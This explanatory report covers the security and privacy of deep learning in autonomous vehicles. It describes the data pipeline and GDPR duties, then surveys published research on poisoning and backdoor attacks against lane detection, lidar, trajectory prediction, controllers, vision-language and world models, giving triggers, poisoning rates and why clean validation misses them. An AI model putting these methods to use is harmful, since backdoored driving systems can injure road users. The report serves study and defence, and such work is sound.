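# Security and Privacy Risks of Deep Learning in Autonomous Vehicles, and What the GDPR Says About Data Leaks

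## How driving systems are trained on data from the road

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates for some or all of a journey. Most of this software now depends on deep learning. Engineers fit a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, to examples of real road scenes instead of writing rules for telling a cyclist from a signpost. Cars record most of these examples on public roads. The recordings and the labels that describe what they show are the training data.

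Collecting data this way carries two risks. Someone who deliberately alters the training data, an attack called poisoning, can make the trained network drive dangerously. The recordings also show people who never agreed to be filmed, along with the place and time, and these recordings can leak from a company that stores many of them together.

### Where these systems drive in Europe

In late 2026, some cars on European roads use supervised driving systems, in which a human driver watches the road and stays responsible. There are also a small number of robotaxis, which carry passengers and may have nobody at the wheel.

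The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, provisionally approved Tesla's supervised system on 10 April 2026 (Traficom, 2026). The RDW stresses that a car with this system is not self-driving and that the driver must remain in control. Eleven countries permitted the system by mid-November (Herger, *Tesla FSD Now Permitted in 11 European Countries*, 2026), and Italy followed a week later (Herger, *Italy Becomes the 12th European Country to Approve Tesla’s FSD*, 2026). The EU's member states vote on 15 December on whether to approve it for the whole Union. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the population, and a rejection would also cancel the national permits (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). France, long one of the more vocal critics, now intends to vote in favour.

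Robotaxis are much rarer. In September the Chinese company Pony.ai and its Croatian partner Verne began Europe's first driverless passenger rides under Croatian rules, on a 22 km route between Verne's headquarters, a business district and the airport in Zagreb. The only EU-wide approval route for fully automated cars is capped at 1,500 vehicles a year, as Popa (2026) explains in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*. In London, Uber and the British company Wayve have carried paying passengers since 3 September, with a licensed driver in every car. Britain opened a permit scheme for driverless trials in May, but by early September no operator in London had completed the scheme's first stage, Popa (2026) found in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. Uber and Wayve's trial may use at most 15 cars, according to Nordqvist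 (2026) in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*.

Customers' cars therefore supply far more road experience than robotaxis do. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the supervised system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands by mid-June, or some 600 km per car in about two months. That total distance is a small addition to the "billions of kilometers" of driving on which Tesla says it trained the system, in a statement quoted by Electrek (2026). Neither number measures stored video, because a car discards most of what its cameras film.

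### The law that covers the recordings

Because the recordings show people, they fall under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It applies to organisations established in the EU, wherever they keep their servers, and to organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Britain kept a very similar law after leaving the EU. The GDPR protects personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Faces and voices qualify. The law firm CMS argues in *Data protection and Physical AI* that scans from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, often qualify too, because body shape and gait, combined with place and time, can single a person out. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and it bears the main duties.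 A processor, such as a labelling firm, handles the data on the controller's behalf. A manufacturer that only hosts data for a fleet operator is a processor, but CMS considers it a controller once it uses the data to train its own models.

### From the street to the server

When a driver brakes hard for a child who steps out from behind a parked van, the car's cameras are already running, because the assistance software needs their images to find lanes and obstacles. Whether the scene leaves the car depends on the manufacturer's software and the owner's choice. According to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, the car processes camera images on board by default. Tesla receives recordings only if the owner has agreed to share data for "fleet learning", the company's term for improving its software with customers' driving. BMW started a similar programme in Germany on 1 April, also with the owner's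 consent, according to TopGir's *BMW iX3 and i3 Models Record Video While Driving*. BMWBlog reports that BMW has since extended the programme in Europe.

Software in the car then selects which data to keep. The manufacturer defines the events to record, such as a collision or a near miss, and the software saves a short clip when one occurs. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* puts the size of a clip at several megabytes. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* distinguishes fleet-learning recordings from safety recordings. Safety recordings follow a serious event such as an airbag deployment, last up to 30 seconds and are linked to a Tesla account. According to All About Industries' *BMW Collects Image Data from Customer Vehicles*, a BMW clip includes images, readings from the other sensors, and the car's speed, direction and steering angle.

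Several people have influenced the clip by this point. The owner decided whether to share it, and the driver's braking is part of what it records. The manufacturer decided how its software would select clips. Any passer-by can also affect what a camera films by putting an object in front of it, without touching a computer.

TopGir's *BMW iX3 and i3 Record Your Unfortunate Moments on the Road* describes how BMW's software obscures faces and number plates as far as technically possible before upload, and how its servers delete the vehicle identification number on arrival. TopGir concludes that nobody can then link a recording to a car. BMW is more cautious in its public notice, stating that it cannot identify the people in a clip without additional information about the place, time and situation. Someone who has that information may be able to identify them.

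Manufacturers and their contractors also run their own test cars, which don't require customers' consent. Tesla's test cars carry its markings and collect road data for research and testing, according to its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023), and the Danish version adds that they send images and video to the company's servers. The engineering contractor IAV makes camera drives to develop automated driving, according to its *Datenschutzhinweise Kamerafahrten* (2025). Volkswagen lists other road users, number plates and the text on shops and street signs among the things its test cars film, and its van division also records sound inside the vehicle, according to Volkswagen Nutzfahrzeuge's *Privacy Policy on Video Data Recording in the Context of Test Drives*.

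Once the clip is in storage, more people can open it. The manufacturer's engineers can read it and, with the right permissions, overwrite or delete it. If the clip is stored on a cloud host's machines, the host's administrators may be able to read it too, unless the manufacturer alone holds the encryption keys. Partner companies may also have access. BMW and the chipmaker Qualcomm record road video together in jointly operated test cars, and in a notice quoted by BMWBlog, BMW reserves the right to pass video from customers' cars to technology partners and even to other manufacturers. Each copy is another place the recording can leak from, and correcting or deleting the original does not automatically correct or delete a partner's copy.

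### Labelling

The clip shows a child, but the file contains no label identifying the child. For many tasks, a human annotator has to add one by drawing a box around the child in each frame and marking it "pedestrian". Carmakers often hire outside firms for this work. They also use large networks to generate draft labels, which annotators then correct. When they do, an error in the labelling network can spread through many clips at once.

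A labelling contractor's staff both view the images and write the labels that the network learns from. When Volkswagen shares test-drive video with service providers, it binds them with the data-processing agreements that Article 28 of the GDPR requires. These agreements restrict what a contractor may do with a recording, but they do not make wrong labels easier to notice.

### Training: reducing a loss

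A network uses adjustable numbers called weights to turn an input, here a camera frame, into an output. At first the weights are arbitrary, and so are the outputs. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far an output is from the label.

Take the frame with the child, and suppose that a half-trained network assigns probability 0.7 to "pedestrian", 0.2 to "cyclist" and 0.1 to "empty road". A common loss for this kind of task is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled answer. With the label "pedestrian" the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. Had the network given 0.95, the loss would have been about 0.05. The training program averages the loss over all N examples:

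L(w) = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here w stands for the weights, xᵢ for a recording, yᵢ for its label, f for the network and ℓ for the loss on a single example. The program then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the average, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The gradient, ∇L(w), collects those directions, and η sets the size of the step. In practice, the program takes many thousands of steps, estimating the gradient for each one from a small batch of examples.

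Neither formula measures what was actually on the street. If an annotator marks the frame "empty road", the loss rises to −ln 0.1, about 2.3, and the program adjusts the weights to make "empty road" more likely for similar images. A single wrong label among a million correct ones will usually have little effect, but poisoning is possible because training uses false labels in the same way as true ones.

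Much of the material at this stage comes from outside the company. Universities and carmakers publish datasets of labelled road scenes that anyone can download, and developers often start from a pretrained model, a network that someone else has already trained on a large, general collection of images or text. The publisher of a dataset can alter it before release, and so can anyone who gains control of the site that hosts it. A pretrained model is harder to check because it is a file of weights, often supplied without the data it was trained on.

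### Validation and release

Engineers keep some clips out of training and use them to test the network, because it may have memorised its training examples. If the test clips are near copies of the training clips, the score will be too high. This can happen when two frames filmed by the same car a tenth of a second apart are split between training and testing, since they are almost identical. Machine-learning researchers call this fault data leakage, but privacy lawyers use nearly the same term for the unauthorised disclosure of personal data. In this report, "data leak" always means disclosure, and the testing fault is called "train-test leakage".

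Regulators then run their own checks. The RDW tested Tesla's system for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, in over 1,000 test runs, and reviewed the company's driving data and statistical analysis. These checks provide substantial evidence about how the finished system drives, but in its account, the RDW does not mention inspecting the recordings and labels used to train the network. A road test can reveal only faults that occur during the test, so it could miss a backdoor, a learned fault that stays hidden until a chosen object or pattern appears.

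After approval, the manufacturer sends the new software to its cars wirelessly. Anyone who controlled that channel could change every car in the fleet at once, so manufacturers sign their updates cryptographically and cars reject files without a valid signature. A signature proves where the file came from but offers no protection if the training data were already corrupt. Regulators can require fresh approval for changes. In November the RDW agreed to changes Tesla had requested, including a cut from 50% to 10% in how far the car may exceed the speed limit, as Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The updated cars keep recording clips, which are used in the next round of training.

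### Modular, end-to-end and vision-language-action systems

The child in the clip needs a box and a label only if part of the system is meant to detect pedestrians. In a modular system, a perception module finds and tracks the objects around the car, including pedestrians, a prediction module estimates where they will go, and a planning module chooses a path. IAMLIS's *Privacy Notice for projects run by the ‘Kooperative Autonome Systeme’ research group* covers a group that divides its work in much this way. Engineers can inspect what passes from one module to the next to find out whether the car failed to detect the child or detected the child and planned badly.

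An end-to-end system is a network, or several networks trained together, that turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking. Its main label is often what the human driver did. The loss might be the average distance between the path the network proposes and the path the driver took over the next few seconds. This removes much of the hand labelling, so the contractor has less influence on the system and drivers have more, because their behaviour is treated as correct. Many end-to-end designs also output object detections, so the two types overlap.

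Vision-language-action models take in camera images and text or speech, and produce movements. They usually start from a model that its developer pretrained on text and pictures from the internet. This adds another supplier, as well as training data that the carmaker did not collect and probably cannot review in full.

All three kinds are in use in 2026. Ordinary lane-keeping and emergency-braking functions are still largely modular. Wayve (2026), whose software drives the London cars, describes its technology as end-to-end. Tesla switched its American software to an end-to-end network for city driving in 2024, although the RDW warns against treating the American and European versions as the same. In China, the carmaker Li Auto began delivering a vision-language-action system to customers in 2025.

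### Corruption in training and attacks on a finished model

An attacker can also target the trained network instead of its training data. For instance, stickers on a stop sign may cause a network trained on untampered data to misread the sign. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. The attacker has to find an input that exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, but does not change the network's weights.

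Poisoning happens before or during training, earlier than an attack with adversarial examples. The attacker must influence the recordings, the labels or a pretrained model, but may need no access to any car afterwards, because the official update carries the fault to every vehicle that installs it. Both attacks can look the same from the roadside, with a strange sign and a car that fails to stop. Engineers can counter adversarial examples by hardening the network or checking its inputs, but to repair a poisoned network they need to find the altered examples and usually train it again without them.

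## How corrupted training data changes what a network does

### Accidental errors

Most wrong labels are accidents. An annotator working through thousands of frames might overlook a child behind a parked van or mark a motorcyclist as a cyclist. Overlooked objects are a particular problem for detection networks because training usually treats everything outside the labeled boxes as background, including a child the annotator missed.

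The harm depends on where the mistakes fall. Take a large group of similar frames, each showing a child at the kerb, and let q be the share in which annotators overlooked the child. If the network gives "pedestrian" the probability p on all of these frames, its average loss over the group is

−(1 − q) ln p − q ln(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = 1 − q, so training lowers the network's confidence by the labels' error rate. At q = 3%, the confidence settles near 0.97, and the car still detects the child. But annotators are more likely to miss children who are far away or half hidden. If they miss 60% of those children, the network's confidence for them settles near 0.40, and software that ignores detections below 0.5 discards them. The error rate over the whole dataset could still be 3%. The effect is somewhat weaker in real networks, since they also learn about half-hidden children from frames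 of clearly visible ones.

Testing may not reveal the problem. If the same annotators labelled the validation frames, they probably overlooked the same kind of child there, and the test then counts the network's miss as correct.

### Poisoning and backdoors

An attacker can corrupt training data so that a network's error rate rises to 100% for one narrow group of scenes and stays the same for all others. This is called a backdoor. The network drives normally until a trigger appears, which can be an object, a pattern or the behaviour of another car. A backdoor is therefore harder to find than poisoning that makes a network worse at everything, which a developer would soon notice.

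Let e be the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. The average loss then splits into two parts:

L(w) = (1 − e) L_clean(w) + e L_poison(w)

L_clean is the average loss on the untouched examples. L_poison is the average loss on the altered ones, measured against the answer the attacker wants.

A poisoning rate of 1% sounds too low to matter. In a set of a million frames it means 10,000 altered frames, which at ten frames a second is about 17 minutes of video out of nearly 28 hours. Suppose that the network already does well on ordinary frames, with an average loss of 0.05, but gives the attacker's answer a probability of only 1% when the trigger is in view. Its loss on an altered frame is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and the total is

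0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 4.6 ≈ 0.0495 + 0.046 ≈ 0.096

The altered frames make up 1% of the data but nearly half of the loss. If the network learns to give the attacker's answer a probability of 0.95 on those frames, the total loss falls to about 0.05. The network can do this without getting worse on ordinary frames if it can tell them from triggered ones, which a distinctive trigger makes easy. A much higher poisoning rate would give less weight to the clean examples, and accuracy on ordinary frames would start to fall.

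### Why clean validation data cannot reveal a backdoor

Two networks could give identical outputs on every frame without the trigger, but when the trigger is present, one could still detect the child while the other reports an empty road. A validation score depends only on the outputs for the validation frames, so if none of them contains the trigger, both networks get the same score, however many frames the developer tests. In practice, poisoning also slightly changes the outputs on frames without the trigger, so the scores differ slightly. Researchers report this difference as the loss of normal accuracy.

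The developer may instead set aside 100,000 frames for testing, chosen at random from the poisoned set of a million. About 1,000 of these contain the trigger and carry the attacker's labels. The backdoored network matches those labels, while a sound network's correct answers are marked as errors, so the sound network scores a percentage point lower.

A trigger can also appear by chance in correctly labelled validation data. If it appears in five frames out of 100,000, a backdoor that works every time lowers accuracy by 0.005 percentage points, a difference too small for anyone to investigate. Finding a backdoor requires other methods, such as searching the training data or the network for signs of tampering.

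Researchers have built backdoors into most parts of a driving system. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases containing the trigger in which the network does what the attacker wants. Each team defines success differently, so a 90% rate for lane detection is not comparable to a 90% rate for path prediction.

### Lane detection

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes the first backdoor attack on lane detection. It assumes an attacker at a data vendor or labelling firm who can alter a small number of images and labels but does not know what type of network the developer will train. A labelling contractor could realistically have this level of access. The trigger is an unusual arrangement of traffic cones.

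Han and colleagues altered between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public collection of road scenes, or 0.6% to 2.8% of the total. They measured the angle between the true direction of the road and the direction implied by the detected lanes. On ordinary images, four types of backdoored network were off by 0.5° to 2.7° on average, about the same as uncorrupted networks. When the trigger was in view, the average error rose to between 18.5° and 25.7°. Twenty altered images worked almost as well as a hundred. They put the overall success rate at about 96%, although each test set held only 50 images.

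They also built a version of the attack that survives a visual check of the labels. Developers normally shrink images before training on them. The team altered images so that the full-size version looked ordinary and matched its label, while the shrunken version showed a different road with the trigger in it. This attack produced average errors of 21° to 35°. The attacker has to predict how the developer will shrink the images, but only a few methods are common. A reviewer would have to look at the shrunken images to have a chance of noticing the attack.

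Finally, the team ran backdoored networks on two vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. The small vehicle's network identified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, and the vehicle turned left and hit the trees beside the road. This was a closed-loop test because the network's output steered the vehicle. It shows that the attack can work on a physical vehicle, but the team described individual runs and did not give a success rate over repeated trials.

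Later work suggests that the 96% does not hold on busier roads. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, repeated the 2022 attack at a poisoning rate of 10%. On TuSimple, a dataset of motorway scenes, it averaged 89% to 93% on three of four networks and 60% on the fourth. On CULane, a dataset of crowded city scenes, it averaged 63% to 69%. These figures are hard to compare with the original ones because they mostly come from scoring individual points along each lane, but the drop between the two datasets is measured on a single scale.

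Their own attack used an image generator to blend the trigger into the scene and placed it where the network was most sensitive. This raised average success on CULane to between 67% and 77%, and normal accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points. At a poisoning rate of 1%, which the team counted as 177 images, the attack still succeeded 64% of the time on one network and 68% on another, with no loss of normal accuracy.

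This attack requires much more access. The attacker must have the training dataset and know which network design the developer will use. An employee could have both, but a labelling firm that receives its work in batches might have neither. Open-source driving software makes it easier to find out the network design.

Liao and colleagues also photographed real cones on closed roads, by day and by night. The attack worked on 57% of 100 photographs, compared with 74% of altered dataset images for the same network and type of attack. Adding artificial rain, blur or obstructions to the photographs lowered the rate to between 45% and 49%. The team did not test whether the errors would steer a moving car out of its lane.

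### Lidar detection

Lidar produces a cloud of points instead of an image, and a detection network locates vehicles in that cloud. In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed that poisoning the training data can make the network miss a vehicle that has an everyday object on its roof as a trigger.

Their attacker is one of several people who contribute recordings, such as a car owner or the publisher of a dataset. The attacker knows the network's design but cannot see the other contributors' data or influence the training. The scenario is weakest in its assumption that contributors label the data themselves by drawing boxes around vehicles. A dataset publisher could leave out a box, but a malicious car owner could not simply do so in a fleet-learning programme, where the manufacturer arranges the labelling.

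With 2% of the training scans altered, the network missed more than half of the triggered vehicles. At 6% it missed over 70%, and at 14% it missed 92%. The team tested each network on 100 scans from KITTI, a public dataset recorded in Germany. At 14%, the attack succeeded less often against two other network designs, with rates of 63% and 83%.

At the 14% rate, the attack also lowered the main network's recall (the share of real vehicles it finds) by seven percentage points on ordinary scans. Zhang and colleagues regard any loss below ten points as close to normal. A manufacturer that tracks recall between software versions would probably disagree, because missing seven more vehicles in every hundred is a serious regression.

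For a physical test, the team mounted a lidar on a real car and drove it towards a parked saloon, from 30 metres away to 5 metres away. The network failed to detect the saloon in 96% of 187 scans when the trigger was on its roof. A harder-to-spot version of the poisoning reached 94%. These rates are higher than those from the dataset, perhaps because the test involved a single vehicle at close range. The researchers scored the detections and did not let the network control the brakes.

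### Predicting where other cars will go

A prediction module works from the recent movements of nearby vehicles, so the way another car drives can trigger a backdoor in it. Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2024) built the first attack of this kind in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*. They altered recorded paths so that a rare but physically possible movement preceded a false future path, such as a turn towards the autonomous car. They also changed the recorded road layout to make the false path look plausible.

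The tests poisoned 5% of the training data in two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse. An attack counted as successful if it increased the prediction error by more than a metre, roughly enough to put a car in the wrong lane. Against HiVT, the most accurate network tested on Argoverse, the attack succeeded in 91% of cases. Poisoning raised HiVT's average error from 0.66 metres to 0.75 metres on ordinary data and to 3.67 metres when the trigger was present.

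Pourkeshavarz and colleagues describe the attack as unnoticeable, which is fair for HiVT but not for every network. In one test, the average error of a network called TNT rose from 0.95 to 2.09 metres on ordinary data. A developer would notice that the error had more than doubled and would not release the network. Higher poisoning rates made accuracy on ordinary data worse. With half the training data altered, a network called LaneGCN stayed close to its normal accuracy in only about 42% of ordinary cases.

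The attacker does not need to know which network the developer uses. The team designed the altered examples on one network and tested them on another. The attacker does need a copy of the training data, but half of it works nearly as well, with success against HiVT falling from 91% to 86%. Copies of public datasets are easy to get, but it is harder to insert the altered examples into the version that a developer downloads or into a manufacturer's private store. The tests measured only the network's predictions, so they do not show how often the autonomous car would have reacted dangerously.

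### Controllers

The last part of a driving system turns a planned path and speed into throttle, braking and steering commands. It is often a simple feedback formula instead of a neural network. One widely used type, PID, has just three adjustable numbers. Engineers often set these numbers using recorded driving data, and Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues showed in *BADControl* that poisoned recordings can plant a backdoor even in such a simple formula.

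The altered data produce settings that make the controller overreact to one particular rhythm of disturbance. In tests of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, the trigger was that car speeding up and slowing down in this rhythm. The backdoored controller crashed every time the trigger appeared, while a clean controller never crashed. In tests of lane keeping, with altered road markings as the trigger, 62% of the vehicle's body crossed into the opposing lane, compared with none for a clean controller. The results come from closed-loop simulations and closed-loop physical experiments.

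Ordinary safety testing did little to reveal the fault. An automated tool that searches for dangerous situations found a single crash in 30 trials.

Burbano and colleagues suggest that an attacker could tamper with the data loggers in a manufacturer's test cars or corrupt data from an outside supplier. The first would probably take an insider or a break-in. The second is more plausible for companies that buy or share driving data. However, a controller with three settings is much easier to examine than a network with millions of weights.

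### End-to-end driving

In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) backdoored an end-to-end system. The trigger was a coordinated movement by two other cars, such as both passing the victim at the same moment. The system then turned sharply left or braked hard.

The attacked systems learn by offline reinforcement learning. Their training data are a fixed collection of recorded drives in which every moment has a score, called a reward. The systems learn to choose actions that lead to high total rewards. The attack altered 10% of the data, changing both the recorded actions and the rewards. Each measurement of the resulting systems used 100 closed-loop runs in a driving simulator.

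On the easiest roads, the backdoored system always reached its destination without the trigger, but it failed in 90% to 100% of runs with it, depending on the manoeuvre used as the trigger. On the hardest roads, a clean system failed in 18% of runs, while the backdoored system failed in 56% to 100% with the trigger and 21% to 33% without it. The backdoor therefore raised the failure rate in normal driving on these roads by up to 15 percentage points.

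The attacker has to supply more data than the 10% figure suggests. In early versions, one passing car could set off a backdoor meant for two. To prevent this, the researchers matched the poisoned examples with an equal number in which similar manoeuvres were followed by normal driving. These additions reduced the failure rate for manoeuvres that only resembled the trigger from 78–100% of runs to at most 13%.

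Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker works for a labelling firm, and note that the publishers of nuScenes credit an outside company with labelling its trajectory data. Such a company marks where objects are, but it would not normally write the car's steering commands, which come from the vehicle, or the rewards, which the developer defines. Someone with write access to the stored recordings is therefore a more plausible attacker than an annotator.

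Two further details limit how far the results apply to commercial cars. The simulator gave the system a tidy summary of its surroundings, so it never had to recognise vehicles in camera images. On the hardest roads, the attack was also weakest against behaviour cloning, the method closest to learning from a human driver's choices. A system trained that way failed in 31% of runs with the trigger and 35% without it. The trigger still changed how it drove, increasing its average deviation from a clean system's path more than tenfold.

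### Vision-language models

Vision-language models for driving answer questions about a scene, such as whether it is safe to turn. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make such a model respond too slowly. They added faint reflections to 10% of the training images and put long, irrelevant passages at the start of the matching answers. When a model that has learned this association is shown an image with such a reflection, it writes a long preamble before it answers the question.

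The attack worked poorly, with success rates from 0% to 46% across two models and several kinds of reflection. In one case, the average answer grew from 177 words to 229. Even 177 words is far too long for a braking decision, so a car that depended on such answers would be unsafe without any attack. The attacker needs to edit both the training images and the written answers, which a labelling firm or dataset publisher could do. The reflections were digital overlays, and the team did not try to produce them with real glass.

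Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, report much higher rates. They combined two triggers, graffiti on a building and a question asked in a different language from the training questions. At poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%, the attack succeeded in 75%, 95% and 100% of cases on the larger of two models. These percentages are probably rough, because every success rate they report is a multiple of 5%, as a test on 20 triggered examples would produce.

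Most of the effect came from the change of language, which alone averaged 95% on the larger model and 85% on the smaller one. Graffiti alone averaged 12% and 30%. Anyone at the roadside can paint a wall, but they cannot change the language of the questions inside a car, which usually come from the manufacturer's own software. The risk is more plausible in a system that takes spoken requests from passengers.

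Poisoning had a small, mixed effect on normal answers. On the smaller model, some measures of similarity to the reference answers improved and others got slightly worse. Wang and colleagues present the attack as data poisoning, but their method also specifies how to fine-tune the model, that is, how to continue training it on the driving data. A company controls that step if it supplies a ready-tuned model, but not if it only supplies labels. Both this study and the one on reflections tested answers to questions, without using a vehicle.

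The closest evidence for vision-language-action models, which produce movements, comes from robot arms. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered 1% of the demonstrations used to train an arm. In one set of simulated tasks, the arm carried out the attacker's task in 86.4% of trials with the trigger, such as picking up the wrong object and placing it where the attacker wanted. Without the trigger, it completed its proper task 95.2% of the time, compared with 97.6% for a clean model. The attack also worked on a real arm.

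These results come from robot arms, and steering a car through traffic is a different problem. The attacker also had full control of the fine-tuning and used it to keep the normal demonstrations from outweighing the altered ones. Two older attacks that only mixed altered and normal demonstrations averaged just 8% to 18% at the same poisoning rate. Those lower figures are a better guide to what an attacker could achieve by slipping recordings into a dataset without any influence over the training.

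### Video world models

A video world model takes the last few camera frames and predicts the next ones. In some driving systems, a second network called an action module uses this forecast to choose the car's path. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) plants a backdoor in the world model. When an oncoming delivery rider in yellow appears, the backdoor makes a person vanish from the forecast.

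World models need no annotators because they learn to predict what the camera recorded next. The researchers inserted the rider into the early frames of many clips but left the later frames unchanged, showing a clear road. From these clips, the world model learned that this rider disappears.

The attack does not need altered action labels. The developer trains the action module on genuine recordings of human driving, from which it learns to continue when the forecast shows a clear road and to avoid a person in the way. When the yellow rider appears, the world model falsely forecasts a clear road, and the action module continues, as it was trained to. An auditor who checked every recorded steering decision would find no errors. The later video frames are genuine too, so the only evidence in the training data is in the early frames.

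When 5% of the training clips were altered, the model left the rider out of its forecast in 92.5% of triggered cases, and the action module's output was to keep going in 90.3%. Both errors occurred together in 86.2% of cases, compared with 70% when 2.5% of the clips were altered and 12.5% for a clean model. These tests used only clips showing the rider in every early frame. In a test that also included clips showing the rider in only some early frames, both errors occurred together in about 65% of cases at the 5% poisoning rate.

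The backdoored models produced more realistic video than the clean one, and their planned paths on ordinary clips were slightly more accurate, so a developer choosing between them on those scores would have picked a backdoored model.

The attacker needs to get edited clips into the data used to fine-tune the world model. Shuai and colleagues argue that developers often use outside recordings and downloadable models, which would give the attacker an opening. Fewer people also look at each clip because the clips are not labelled. A manufacturer that trains only on video from its own cars would be harder to attack, because the attacker would have to tamper with the stored files. Staging the scene in front of a camera would not work, since the rider has to vanish between one frame and the next.

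The evidence is still limited. The team tested one open-source system with a single front camera and one trigger, and they did not let the system drive, so they measured no collisions. They list only 28 triggered validation clips for the 5% setting. If they calculated the success rates from about that many clips, each clip shifts a rate by more than three percentage points.

The backdoor also responded to things that only resembled the trigger. The combined failure rate was 25% for a rider in blue and 31% for a yellow bicycle, at least twice the clean model's rate for the yellow rider. Someone testing the car with many different cyclists might therefore notice a problem without guessing the trigger. An attacker could try to prevent this with extra examples of normal behaviour, as Chen and colleagues did in their simulator, but would then have to insert more data.

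## How a wrong output becomes a collision

Most of the backdoor tests showed only a wrong output, such as a missing box or a false path. That output has to pass through the rest of the driving system before it can cause a collision. In a modular system, a tracker links detections of the same object across successive frames, and prediction, planning and control then use the result. Any of these steps can correct an earlier error or make it worse. False detections pass through the same steps and can make a car brake hard for no reason with traffic close behind it.

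### How many frames a car can afford to miss

Suppose that a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, when a pedestrian steps into its path 30 metres ahead and stays there. The road is dry and the car does not steer. The brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the first frame in which the network detects the pedestrian, and from then on the car slows at a constant 7 m/s². Its stopping distance is

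d = vt + v²/(2a) = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9²/(2 × 7) ≈ 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 m

This leaves 9.3 metres to spare. At ten frames a second, the car covers 1.39 metres per frame, so it can still stop in time if the network misses the pedestrian in six frames. After k missed frames, the distance left for braking is s = 30 − 6.9 − 1.39k. If this distance is too short to stop, the car hits the pedestrian at a speed of √(v² − 2as).

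| Missed frames | Distance left for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1 m | Stops 9.3 m short |
| 6 | 14.7 m | Stops 0.9 m short |
| 7 | 13.3 m | Impact at about 9 km/h |
| 10 | 9.2 m | Impact at about 29 km/h |
| 15 | 2.2 m | Impact at about 46 km/h |

The impact speed rises steeply after the seventh missed frame because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. With seventeen or more missed frames, the car does not brake before the impact.

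The result depends heavily on how hard the car brakes. A car that brakes at a gentler 3.4 m/s² cannot stop within 30 metres even if the network misses nothing, and it hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. The example also assumes that the car brakes after a single detection, but most trackers would require more than one.

### What tracking adds and removes

To avoid reacting to false detections, a tracker typically registers an object only after the network has detected it in several consecutive frames. It deletes the object only after several consecutive misses. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, list the settings of three trackers. The one in Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, registers an object after four detections and deletes it after six misses. The second uses three and five, and the third uses four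 and forty.

Waiting for four detections in a row delays the car in the example by three more frames, so it can miss the pedestrian in only three frames, instead of six, and still avoid a collision. Scattered misses are worse than consecutive ones because each one restarts the count. If the network has a 90% chance of detecting the pedestrian in each frame, independent of the other frames, it takes an average of 5.2 frames to get four detections in a row. At 50%, it takes an average of 30 frames, or three seconds, but the car reaches the pedestrian in 2.2 seconds.

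Once the tracker has registered the pedestrian, the same rules protect the car against missed detections. With Apollo's setting, five misses in a row do not remove the pedestrian from the tracker. With the third tracker, a backdoor would have to hide the pedestrian for four seconds at ten frames a second. A trigger that could cause a collision if it were visible from the start may therefore have no effect if it comes into view after the pedestrian is registered.

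### Fooling a detector without fooling the car

Wang, Luo and colleagues measured how much difference the rest of the system makes. They printed adversarial examples, in this case altered stop signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and recorded how often each of four detection networks missed them at each distance. A driving simulator then dropped detections at those rates and passed the rest to a tracker, planner and controller.

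The most successful attack hid the stop sign in 71% of frames, but none of the attacks made the simulated car run the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h). The attacks worked best at long range, before the car had to react. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and one attacked network still detected the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away.

The team then redesigned the attacks for the distances at which the car decides whether to brake. With the new attacks, the car failed to stop at the sign in about 70% of runs on average, although one attack's success rate was 10% at 25 mph and 100% at 35 mph. The original attacks had been aimed at the wrong distances, so their failure is little evidence of how robust the car was.

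Even without modification, an existing design for a patterned T-shirt caused collisions with pedestrians in 47% of runs on average. The redesigned version caused them in 82%. Collisions were again more frequent at higher speed. The original shirt caused them in 0% to 20% of runs at 25 mph, depending on the network, and in 60% to 100% at 35 mph.

The simulation probably made hiding a sign look harder than it is, because it dropped each frame's detection independently. If a network misses the sign in 60% of frames at random, the chance that it misses a given six frames in a row is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Real misses tend to cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, and a long run of misses makes the tracker delete the sign. The detection networks are also old designs.

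### Tests on commercial cars

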